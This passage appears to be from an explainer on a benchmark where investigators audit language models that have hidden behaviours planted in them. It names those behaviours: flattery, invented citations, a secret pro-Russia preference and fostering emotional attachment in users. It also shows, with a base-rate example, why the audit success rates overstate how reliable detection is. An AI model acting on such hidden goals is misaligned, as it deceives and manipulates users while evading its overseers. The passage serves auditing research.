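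Many of the planted behaviours are habits, such as flattering users or inventing citations. A few are closer to goals, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a wish for users to become emotionally attached. An investigator can find a habit by noticing a pattern, but may have to work out what several different actions have in common to find a goal.

The investigator also knew there was something to find, since every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour. The success rates therefore don't measure how often it would flag a model without one. Suppose one model in a hundred had a hidden behaviour, and an audit flagged 58% of those models and 10% of the rest. Only about one in eighteen of the flagged models would have a hidden behaviour.
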